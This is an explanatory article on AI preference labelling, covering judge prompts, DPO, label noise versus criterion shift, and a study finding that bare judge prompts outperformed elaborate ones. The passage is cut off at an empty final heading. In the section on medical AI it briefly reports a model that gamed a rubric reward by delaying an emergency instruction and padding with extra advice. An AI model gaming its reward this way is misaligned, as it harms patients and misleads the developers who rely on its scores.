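# Do elaborate annotation protocols make AI preference labels noisier?

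## How does an AI model label preferences, and what makes a protocol elaborate?

Preference labelling is a step in training language models. A labeller reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and a developer then trains a model on many thousands of these marks so that its answers come to resemble the preferred ones. Human annotators did this work at first, but since 2022 developers have handed much of it to other language models, called AI judges. A judge's prompt may be a single line asking for a score, or a long document with definitions, a checklist, sample judgments and an instruction to give written reasons. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six prompts of increasing complexity, found that labels from the simplest one produced the best model, and suggested that intricate workflows may add noise.

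Developers need preferences because, for most requests, nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. There is no correct poem, but a reader can still say which one they prefer. Telling a good answer from a bad one is also far easier than writing a good one.

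### From a request to a trained model

In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built a dataset, UltraFeedback, with GPT-4 as the judge. One question in it asks for the best time to take vitamin D supplements. The model Falcon-40B-Instruct replied in two sentences, recommending morning or afternoon and advising the user to see a professional about the dose. Another model, LLaMA2-70B-Chat, gave four numbered tips (in the morning, after time in the sun, with a fatty meal, at the same hour every day), a warning about excess and the same advice to see a professional. For following the instruction, GPT-4 gave the short answer 3 out of 5 and the long one 5. The long answer wins on that score, and the two answers, with the winner labelled, form a preference pair.

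A label is all or nothing, while quality comes in degrees. The usual bridge is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a request $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward. The probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

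where $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the two rewards counts. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%. So the formula already expects some labels to go the wrong way, roughly one in four at a gap of 1. It offers no protection against a labeller who steadily values the wrong thing, because training on that labeller's marks will recover that labeller's rewards.

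A reward model is a network that estimates $r$ from labelled pairs. Its training loss for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss shrinks as the network scores the preferred answer further above the rejected one. In the classic pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving far from its original version. Some reward models output only a number. Others, including AI judges, write their score or verdict as text, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls these generative.

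Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did away with the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. If a language model $\pi$ has found the best trade-off between reward and the drift penalty, then its own probabilities reveal the reward: it equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the request. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra term is too expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the pairs themselves:

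$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

The formula measures how much more likely the model is than its frozen copy to write the preferred answer, then subtracts the same quantity for the rejected answer. Training makes this difference larger. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all pairs. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs where the model currently ranks the rejected answer higher.

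That weighting can give a wrong label more influence than a right one. Suppose the model has learned to rank the truly better answer higher, with a difference of 1 inside the brackets. The pair gets a weight of about 0.27 if its label is right and about 0.73 if it is wrong. The loss corrects the model most strongly where it disagrees with the label, whether the model or the label is mistaken.

### Why AI labels replaced many human ones

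The most obvious reason to use AI labels is cost. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labeling a pair of summaries cost $0.06 with AI, at GPT-4's 2023 prices, and $0.67 with a human. According to Lambert's textbook, serious human data collection costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many new teams skip human data collection altogether.

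Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, who introduced the practice in *Constitutional AI* (2022), also wanted to change what the labels reward by editing a short list of principles, without paying for a new round of labels each time. They gave the judge a conversation, two candidate replies marked (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random from a set of 16, such as a request to choose the less harmful reply. The label was the pair of probabilities that the judge assigned to the two letters. They produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

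UltraFeedback applied the idea to general chat with a deliberately elaborate protocol. Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 instructions and four answers to each from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored every answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each score from 1 to 5. The prompt included all four answers and required a rationale for each rating. To train a reward model, the team averaged each answer's four ratings and treated the higher-scoring answer in a pair as preferred. They presented each of these features as a way to reduce ambiguity or randomness.

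Practice in 2025 and 2026 is more mixed. DPO remains a standard stage. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a set of open Japanese models, describes it as the step after supervised fine-tuning. But the pairs do not always come from a judge. The open models Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 used an UltraFeedback-style pipeline. For the reasoning version of their successor, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports, the developers paired an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and took the larger model's answer as preferred. For the ordinary chat version, they combined such pairs with AI-judged ones and found that each kind helped. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared the two sources of labels on the same answers. GPT-4o's labels and the rule "bigger model wins" led to comparable models, except on one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. So a model's scores after training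 can be an insensitive measure of how good its labels were.

Some teams have people label only a small share of the items. In *RLTHF* (2025), human annotators labelled a targeted 6–7%, and the resulting model beat one trained entirely on human labels. Other teams don't store preference pairs. In the experiments in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored new answers against a rubric during training.

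All these schemes replace the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that a judge does, as described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book. The judge's biases can then carry over into the trained model. How close the two probabilities are depends on the judge and on the labelling protocol: the prompt, the number of answers in it, any guidelines or explanation, and the rule that turns outputs into a label.

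### Five choices that make a protocol simple or elaborate

The developer has to decide how many answers the judge sees at once. In a pointwise protocol, the judge scores each of the two answers in a separate run, and the developer compares the scores. In a pairwise protocol, the judge sees both answers together. UltraFeedback showed the judge four answers at once.

When a prompt contains more than one answer, an AI judge can favour one because of where it appears, a tendency called position bias. Lee and colleagues measured it by asking for a verdict, swapping the two answers and asking again. A judge that considers only the content should pick the same answer both times, so picking the same position twice suggests bias. The largest version of Google's PaLM 2 picked the same position in 18% of cases, the middle one in 21% and the smallest in 56%. In those cases, the largest model nearly always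 chose the answer shown first, while the smaller two nearly always chose the one shown second.

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge both orders and average the results. If a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.7 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.55, a weak preference for A instead of two contradictory ones. Averaging cancels a consistent bias towards one position but requires twice as many judgments. Newer judges still need it. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) found position and length biases in current open-weight models and traced both to directions in the models' internal activity that the researchers could switch off.

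Guidelines describe what the judge should value or what each score means, and they vary widely in length. The "Base" prompt of Lee and colleagues for summaries contains little more than an instruction to choose the better of two summaries. Their "Detailed" prompt has a paragraph each on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much like instructions for a human annotator. A rubric is a set of criteria with descriptions of performance, and a checklist is a rubric made up of yes/no questions. In the most elaborate protocol of He and colleagues, a small language model wrote four to seven such questions for each request, and the prompt instructed the judge to base its scores on how many of them an answer satisfied and how well.

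An explanation is text that the judge writes about the answers before its verdict. Lee and colleagues first asked the judge for its reasoning, then pasted that reasoning back into the prompt and read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next word. The verdict therefore depends on the reasoning as well as on the answers.

Worked examples are complete sample judgments that come before the item the model has to label. Each contains a different request, two answers to it, the correct verdict and sometimes the reasons for that verdict. Lee and colleagues chose theirs by hand to cover a range of topics.

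Finally, the developer may combine several outputs into one label. A judge assigns a probability to each score it might give, and these probabilities form its judgment distribution. Suppose it puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 for one answer, and 60% on a 7 and 40% on a 6 for the other. Taking the most likely score gives 7 for both, a tie. Weighting each score by its probability gives 7.4 and 6.6, so the first answer wins. A cruder way to estimate the same information is to run the judge several times with some randomness and average the results, as He and colleagues did with five runs. The developer may also average over orders, principles or aspects of quality.

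### One pair, two prompts

The two prompts below are illustrations in the style of those that He and colleagues print, for the vitamin D pair. The bare one runs once for each answer:

> Here is a user's question and one answer to it. How good is the answer overall? Reply with a single number from 0 (worst) to 9 (best).
>
> [the question about vitamin D]
>
> [either the short answer or the long one]

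The elaborate one shows both answers, and runs a second time with the answers swapped:

> Compare two answers to a user's question. A good answer is accurate, covers the important points and does what the user asked. Give 8 or 9 to an answer without real weaknesses, 4 or 5 to a usable answer with gaps, and 0 or 1 to an answer that fails the user.
>
> [a sample judgment on a different question]
>
> [the question about vitamin D, the short answer, the long answer]
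>
> For each answer, say yes or no. Does it name a time of day? Does it mention taking the vitamin with food? Does it warn against taking too much? Does it suggest seeing a professional?
>
> Then explain in a few sentences which answer is better. Last, score both from 0 to 9. More yeses should mean a higher score.

The elaborate prompt spells out what "good" means, which the bare prompt leaves entirely to the judge. Its opening lines name three qualities and tie scores to descriptions, which should keep the judge from giving one mediocre answer a 6 and the next a 4. The sample judgment shows the format, but if the longer answer wins in the sample, the judge may also favor longer answers.

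The checklist has the largest effect. The short answer gets two yeses on these four questions and the long one gets four, so the long answer is almost certain to win. The short answer gets no credit for brevity, though a user who asked when to take a pill might well have wanted two sentences. The explanation, which comes just before the scores, then describes the short answer's gaps. The real data show something similar. The UltraFeedback guideline described a 3 as "Partial Compliance", and GPT-4's rationale for giving the short answer a 3 said that it "partially complies with the instruction" but lacks detail. The guideline's wording clearly influenced the rationale, but one example can't show whether it improved the label.

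### Less ambiguity, or more distraction?

The argument for elaborate protocols starts from the vagueness of "better". Without written standards, a judge may reward accuracy on one item and a friendly tone on the next. Standards keep the meaning consistent, which is why Cui and colleagues split quality into four aspects and documented every score. Guidelines are also the obvious way to ask for something other than the judge's default preferences. A developer who wants harmless replies to dangerous requests, as Bai and colleagues did, has to state that preference.

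The argument for bare protocols is that the judge has already learned what people like from vast amounts of human writing, and usually from preference training, in more detail than any list of criteria could capture. Adding a list then pulls the verdict towards whatever is on it. When worked examples failed to help on two of their three tasks, Lee and colleagues guessed that the judge may already have understood the task well enough for the examples to be "unhelpful or distracting". If these two arguments are right, too little instruction would cause random inconsistency (label noise) and too much would pull verdicts steadily towards the wrong criterion (criterion shift), though a long prompt might also make a judge erratic.

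How much AI judges have learned about human preferences varies with the subject. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested whether they could predict which of two chatbot answers containing advertising people would prefer, or whether people would call it a tie. Eight frontier models, given no worked examples, scored at most about 48% when the advertising was labelled as such and 50% when it was not. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, reached 51% and 56% after DPO on human comparisons, so there was a human preference to learn that the frontier models had not fully learned. The test doesn't show whether a page of guidelines would have helped them, because all eight got the same prompt.

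## What counts as noise in a preference label?

Suppose a judge marks the long vitamin D answer as better, although most users would have chosen the short one. This may be label noise, meaning the verdict was close to random and another run could have reversed it. It may instead be criterion shift, meaning the checklist led the judge to favor the long answer and would do so on every run. Or the label may not be a mistake. If 60% of users want two sentences and 40% want the full list, the label matches the preference of the 40%.

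People call all of these "noisy labels", but they have different remedies. Collecting more labels helps against noise. Only a different protocol or judge helps against criterion shift. When people really disagree, somebody has to decide whom the model should serve. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) similarly separates a judge's random instability from systematic bias, sensitivity to the protocol and disagreement between judges.

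### A judge can be steady and wrong

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared an AI judge with human readers of short stories. The researchers built 60 pairs of stories from 20 premises. Each pair had one story from a model trained for step-by-step reasoning (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and one from a counterpart without that training (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). Seven students of English and psychology read every pair without knowing which model wrote which story, and 55.2% of their votes went to the reasoning model's story. The AI judge scored each story separately on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and favored the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs.

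The judge was consistent. It combined five configurations of models and prompts, and each favoured the same side in 87% to 99% of the comparisons that were not ties. The researchers had selected these configurations using human ratings of an older set of stories. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.644 with those ratings, but that figure is probably too high because the same ratings were used for the selection.

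The two headline numbers don't by themselves show that the judge departed from readers' preferences. If readers had split 55 to 45 on every pair, a judge that always picked the more popular story would have correctly chosen the reasoning model all 60 times. The DeepSeek pairs are better evidence of a shift. The reasoning model got only 42.9% of the readers' votes there, but the judge chose it in 19 of 20 pairs, and judge and readers agreed on the overall winner just 30% of the time. With 20 pairs, the readers' lean could be chance, but nothing in their votes matches the judge's near-unanimous preference. It is unclear what drove that preference. Stories with shorter sentences got higher scores, but the two DeepSeek models write sentences of almost the same length.

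Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 other judges and found the same combination in two of them. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 0.95 for test-retest reliability but strongly favoured answers in one position. Agreement between judges is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, but agreed only weakly with the human consensus.

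Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured steadiness and sensitivity separately. They asked judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the wording, and others changed the correct verdict, as human annotators confirmed. When the judges were set to be about equally steady, their verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the wording-only edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that changed the correct verdict. Neither rate limits the other, since a judge that gave every answer a 7 would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

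### What random errors cost

Write a label for the truly better answer as +1 and a label for the other one as −1. If the judge flips the correct label at random with probability $e$, the average label is

$$(1-e)\cdot 1 + e\cdot(-1) = 1-2e$$

Half the signal is lost at $e = 0.25$, and all of it at $e = 0.5$. The scatter of individual labels does not shrink with the signal, and averaging $n$ labels reduces that scatter only by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Making up for the lost signal therefore takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels.

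Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved a version of this for preference training. With a version of DPO corrected for flips, the trained model falls short of the best possible one by an amount of the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of trainable parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. To hold this fixed as $e$ rises, $n$ has to grow by $1/(1-2e)^2$. That means 1.6 times as much data at a flip rate of 10%, 4 times at 25% and 25 times at 40%. The proof assumes a simplified model and a known flip rate, and it bounds the shortfall from above, so these multiples are a guide rather than a law.

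The formula converts a small gain in accuracy into an equivalent amount of extra data. Suppose an elaborate protocol gets 78% of labels right, a bare one gets 76%, and all the errors are random. Then $1-2e$ is 0.56 for the elaborate protocol and 0.52 for the bare one. Since $(0.56/0.52)^2 \approx 1.16$, 10,000 labels from the elaborate protocol are worth about as much as 11,600 from the bare one. If the elaborate protocol costs twice as much per label, the developer would do better to buy more of the cheaper labels, as long as there are more pairs to label.

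The corrected loss itself is simple. For each pair, take the ordinary DPO loss $\mathcal{L}$ for the label as given, and the loss $\mathcal{L}'$ for the label reversed, and combine them:

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L} - e\,\mathcal{L}'}{1-2e}$$

This equals the loss on clean labels when averaged over the random flips. The subtraction removes the average effect of the wrong labels but increases variance. It needs a value for $e$, which in practice the developer has to find by trial.

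Experiments support the idea that random errors do limited harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on unaltered labels scored 0.843 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The score fell to 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were replaced at random, and to 0.757 when half were. It came close to chance, at 0.532, only when every label was random.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reinforcement learning with automatic checks, found much the same in a neighbouring field. In these studies, a program or a model accepts or rejects each answer. Errors in the checks multiply the signal by 1 minus the rate of wrong acceptances minus the rate of wrong rejections, or $1-2e$ when both rates equal $e$. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, against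 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, and where the training budget is fixed, slower learning means a worse final model.

### Why more data does not cure a criterion shift

Random flips turn $p$, the Bradley-Terry probability that people prefer one answer to another, into

$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

This pulls every preference towards 50% but never past it, as long as $e$ is below one half. With 20% flips, a gap of 2 (88%) looks like a gap of about 1 (73%). The preferred answer still gets most of the labels, so with enough data a reward model ranks the two correctly.

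A criterion shift adds something to the gap instead:

$$\tilde p = \sigma(\Delta r + b)$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the true gap and $b$ is a bonus for whatever the protocol makes the judge overvalue. Suppose 38% of users prefer the long vitamin D answer, a gap of −0.5, and the checklist gives that answer a bonus of 2. The judge then picks it 82% of the time, and a reward model fitted to the judge's labels learns a gap of +1.5. Collecting ten times as many labels would only make the estimate of 1.5 more precise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same argument about human raters whose working conditions push their judgments in a common direction.

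In the story study, a reward model whose only input was which kind of model wrote each story would learn a gap of about 0.2 in favour of reasoning models from the readers' votes, and about 4.1 from the judge's verdicts.

An early experiment, by Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, shows both kinds of error at work after training. They started from a model that human evaluators preferred to a reference model 44% of the time, and trained it on three sets of labels. One set came from 13 varied AI annotators, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random to imitate human variability. It brought no gain: the trained model won 43%. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt brought the win rate to 50%, and labels from people brought it to 55%. Yet the human labels were far less consistent than GPT-4's. A single human label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, while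 for GPT-4 the figure was 10%. So scattered labels with the right criterion beat steady labels with a slightly different one. (The evaluators were crowdworkers too, which favours the human labels, but then matching people's preferences was the aim.)

Part of a protocol can by itself shift labels in one direction. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), an AI judge accepted or rejected items from two video question-answering datasets, with worked examples in its prompt. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than that of the human consensus. When the examples were tilted equally strongly towards rejection, its acceptance rate did not change. If the examples had only added random error, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections would both have increased.

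An error can also be systematic and harmless. A judge that scores every answer one point too high changes no pairwise label. *Beyond Binary Preferences* added a systematic miscalibration to the ratings, and accuracy stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, close to the clean result. Systematic errors do harm when they depend on something that differs between the two answers, especially something the trained model can learn to produce. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's success rate on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

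### When the errors cluster

So far $e$ has been the same for every pair, which is unrealistic. Two long, dense answers are harder to compare than two short ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore give each pair $x$ its own flip rate, an assumption called instance-dependent flipping:

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)$$

The equation looks almost the same as before, but it no longer guarantees that the training data favors the better answer. Suppose a judge errs on 5% of ordinary pairs and on 70% of pairs where one answer is much longer, and the second group makes up a fifth of the data. The average error rate is 18%. If a judge made errors evenly at that rate, most labels would be correct for every kind of pair. With this judge, most labels are wrong for the pairs with a large length difference, and more data reinforces the wrong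 lesson. The two judges have the same overall accuracy, so that figure alone can't be used to distinguish them.

Xu and colleagues tested this by flipping the labels of pairs that a small model picked out by features such as length. They then trained models with DPO and measured how often the models ranked clean test pairs correctly. On HH Golden, a dataset where the better answer is usually obvious, accuracy fell from 98.9% with no flips to 93.5%, 83.5%, 73.3% and 58.6% with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped. These accuracies are close to the share of labels left intact, as you would expect if the models learned the flips as a rule and applied it to new pairs.

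Their remedy estimates $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair during training. Pairs with $\varepsilon_x$ near 0.5 then have no effect, and pairs above 0.5 can push training in the opposite direction. The method kept accuracy at 98.8% even with 40% of labels flipped, but the researchers had planted the flips themselves, using the kind of features the method is designed to detect. In real data, a tendency to reject long answers could reflect either fatigue or what the annotators want, and the labels look the same either way.

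### What agreement with people can show

The usual way to estimate a judge's accuracy is to compare its labels with human ones, which contain errors of their own. Let the judge be wrong with probability $e$ and the human with probability $h$, independently of each other. With only two possible labels, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = (1-e)(1-h) + eh = (1-h) - e\,(1-2h)$$

A perfect judge ($e=0$) agrees with only $1-h$ of the human labels, or 80% if a fifth of them are wrong. Human error also shrinks the differences between judges, multiplying them by $1-2h$. With the same error rate, the protocols with 78% and 76% accuracy would show agreement of 66.8% and 65.6%, so a gap of two points becomes 1.2.

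This may partly explain why judges look so alike on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human votes on the answers. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, whose agreement with those votes ranged only from 79% to 85%. On JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness, the same judges ranged from 65% to 96%. The two benchmarks also contain different items, so noise in the votes may not explain all of the similarity. A judge's agreement rate is easier to interpret next to a human's. The AI annotators of Dubois and colleagues matched the majority of three people 65% of the time, nearly as often as another person did (66%).

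The ceiling holds only if the errors are independent. If confident prose misleads both the judge and the human, the probability that both are wrong exceeds $eh$, and agreement rises by twice the excess. A judge that copied every human mistake and made no others would agree with the human 100% of the time. Agreement above the ceiling would therefore point to shared errors.

The formula also treats any departure from the "true" label as an error, which is a poor fit when tastes differ. In the story study, two readers agreed on the overall winner 51.9% of the time. If all their disagreement were error, each reader would be wrong about 40% of the time, and no judge with independent errors could agree with one of them more than 60% of the time. But the readers do not seem to have been careless; they weighted the qualities differently. They were unanimous on a few pairs with a clear difference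 in quality, and for six of the seven readers, the overall choice followed some particular quality fairly closely. Averaging their votes would produce a steadier label, but it may not match any actual reader's preferences.

### Which preference is the real one?

Somebody has to decide which label is correct before any of these formulas can be used. The argument for simple prompts by He and colleagues is about real-world preference, which could mean at least four things: what people vote for on the spot, what experts would say, what a written policy requires, or what users are glad of later.

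Preference labels are most often checked against human votes. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined what those votes capture. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5, and another marked specific errors in the same answers. The researchers calculated how much each type of error lowered the rating. Refusing to answer lowered it the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the material in the request lowered it much less.

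Next, the researchers instructed models to write in a confident or a cautious tone and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers. They then compared the crowdworkers' error counts with their own careful labels on 300 examples. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in confident answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers found more. Across all answers, assertiveness correlated with perceived quality at 0.68. An AI judge that checked facts properly would therefore agree less with the crowdworkers' votes.

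Agreeing with human votes may also require very little understanding. Chen and colleagues found that a predictor using only the surface form of the answers could reproduce 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes.

A deeper doubt is whether a vote always expresses a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue from decades of survey research that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion. They sort responses into four types: non-attitudes, which have no preference behind them; preferences people construct on the spot from whatever is salient; artifacts of the measurement, such as a misread task; and genuine preferences.

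They looked for inconsistencies in two datasets of human ratings. In PRISM, one person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello". They examined 44 cases where someone gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange, and classed 57% of these cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

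Such errors don't cancel out. The more inconsistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points out of 100 on average, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. So the noise in human labels can itself be biased. Whether a model trained on the filtered labels would be better remains an open question. Consistency checks also miss differences in how annotators interpret a criterion, as long as each annotator sticks to one interpretation. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every check, and so will someone who always reads it as "emotionally supportive".

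A written policy removes that ambiguity by decree. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive annotation, which surveys what annotators themselves believe, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one belief set out in guidelines. They had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, in three groups of 20:

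| What the group received | Average agreement between annotators |
|---|---|
| A request for their personal feeling | 73.9% |
| A request to apply criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% |
| A request to apply criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% |

The short definition did not reduce disagreement, and its readers seem to have relied on their own views. The detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement. Under the prescriptive approach that is a success, because any remaining disagreement means that someone misapplied the rules or that the rules have gaps. Under the descriptive approach it is a loss, because the survey was meant to record those differences in belief. The 93.7% figure shows that people can apply the same rule, but not that they or anyone else agree with it.

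Later satisfaction is the hardest yardstick to apply, because it takes time and a way to reach the user again. For the vitamin D question, applying it would mean asking the user a month later whether they were taking the pill properly. Later satisfaction can also conflict with the other three yardsticks. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time.

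### Better by one yardstick, worse by another

This kind of conflict has occurred in medical AI. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes a model trained to score well on rubrics. Judges with a rubric preferred it to the original model, but judges without one rated its answers lower for factual correctness. In another study, the training reward added up points for rubric items. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as to call emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra advice.

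The choice of reference labels can also greatly change a judge's rank. Norman and colleagues used chance-corrected agreement to rank Llama 3.3 70B fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench's human votes and twentieth on JudgeBench's correctness labels.

The same can happen to two labelling protocols, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose a company's written policy and its users' votes favour the same answer in 70% of pairs. An elaborate protocol with guidelines makes the judge follow the policy with 5% random error. A bare prompt leaves it following the users' taste with 15% random error. If the errors are independent of where policy and votes part ways, the agreement formula gives:

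| | Agreement with users' votes | Agreement with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 85% | 64% |
| Elaborate protocol | 68% | 95% |

The elaborate protocol has a third of the bare prompt's random error. It scores 17 points worse against votes because it applies the policy instead of predicting votes, which is why a developer who wants the policy applied would use it. Someone who tested only against votes might wrongly conclude that the protocol's instructions had added noise.

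## What did the study behind the claim find?

In the study behind the claim, He and colleagues labelled answers with six different prompts, trained a model on each set of labels, and judged the labels by the trained models' benchmark scores rather than by users' votes or a written policy. The model trained on labels from the shortest prompt scored highest, and the one trained on labels from the longest prompt scored lowest. The other four models scored almost the same, and only their prompts isolate the effect of guidelines and explanations.

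### Six prompts, one training recipe

He and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had learned to follow instructions but had not yet had any preference training. The requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with GPT-4, and a pool of 17 open models, including the starting model, wrote the answers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the judge, scored four answers to each request from 0 to 9. The researchers turned the scores into preference pairs, sampled 30,000 of the pairs and ran DPO on them for a single pass. They changed only the judge's prompt between runs.

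The simplest prompt contains the conversation, one answer, and a direct request for an overall quality score. The bare pairwise prompt contains two answers and a request for two scores. Three other pairwise prompts add guidelines, an explanation, or both. The team ran every pairwise prompt with the answers in both orders and averaged the scores.

The guidelines in this experiment are only five lines that match scores to descriptions, from 8–9 for an "exceptional response that excels in all aspects" down to 0–1 for one that is severely inadequate or irrelevant. They don't define what makes an answer exceptional. The explanation is brief too, because the judge has to list the pros and cons of both answers "as short as you can" before scoring them.

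The sixth prompt replaces the five score bands with the checklist of questions written for each request. The judge answers each question for both answers with a brief reason, compares the two answers overall, and then scores them.

The protocol comparison used five benchmarks. Models from the GPT-4 family judge the answers on MT-Bench (80 conversations), WildBench (1,024 requests from real users) and Arena-Hard (500 difficult requests). The Eurus suite and LiveBench cover coding, mathematics, reasoning and instruction-following, and programs check most of the answers against known solutions. MT-Bench scores go up to 10, so the team multiplied them by ten before averaging.

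| Judge's prompt | MT-Bench | WildBench | Eurus | LiveBench | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (starting model, no preference training) | 6.38 | 12.50 | 55.77 | 24.3 | 13.8 | 34.03 |
| One answer, bare | 7.20 | 26.80 | 58.27 | 26.4 | 33.8 | 43.45 |
| Two answers, bare | 6.73 | 25.49 | 57.86 | 24.8 | 31.9 | 41.47 |
| Two answers, guidelines | 6.79 | 25.68 | 57.61 | 23.5 | 31.8 | 41.30 |
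| Two answers, explanation | 6.88 | 25.55 | 57.90 | 23.8 | 32.7 | 41.75 |
| Two answers, guidelines and explanation | 6.78 | 25.90 | 57.64 | 22.9 | 31.9 | 41.23 |
| Two answers, checklist and explanation | 6.60 | 24.56 | 57.68 | 23.8 | 29.6 | 40.33 |

All six sets of labels improved the average. Even the checklist labels brought two thirds of the gain that the bare pointwise labels did.

The best and worst protocols are 3.12 points apart. Going from one answer to two accounts for 1.98 of those points, and replacing the guidelines with the checklist accounts for 0.90. Adding guidelines and an explanation to the bare pairwise prompt accounts for the remaining 0.24.

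He and colleagues concluded more broadly that minimalist prompts, which rely on the judge's "innate judgment", "better align with real-world preference signals than complex protocols", and that the trend towards intricate workflows "may inadvertently introduce noise". They suspected that showing the judge two answers at once overloads its context and that the checklist narrowed what it could take into account. They called the gains from explanations and from the five-line guidelines, at most 0.28 points, negligible. Their own reading of the table therefore attributes the damage to pairwise scoring and checklists, which is a narrower claim than their general warning about complexity.

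### Two replications and three wrong averages

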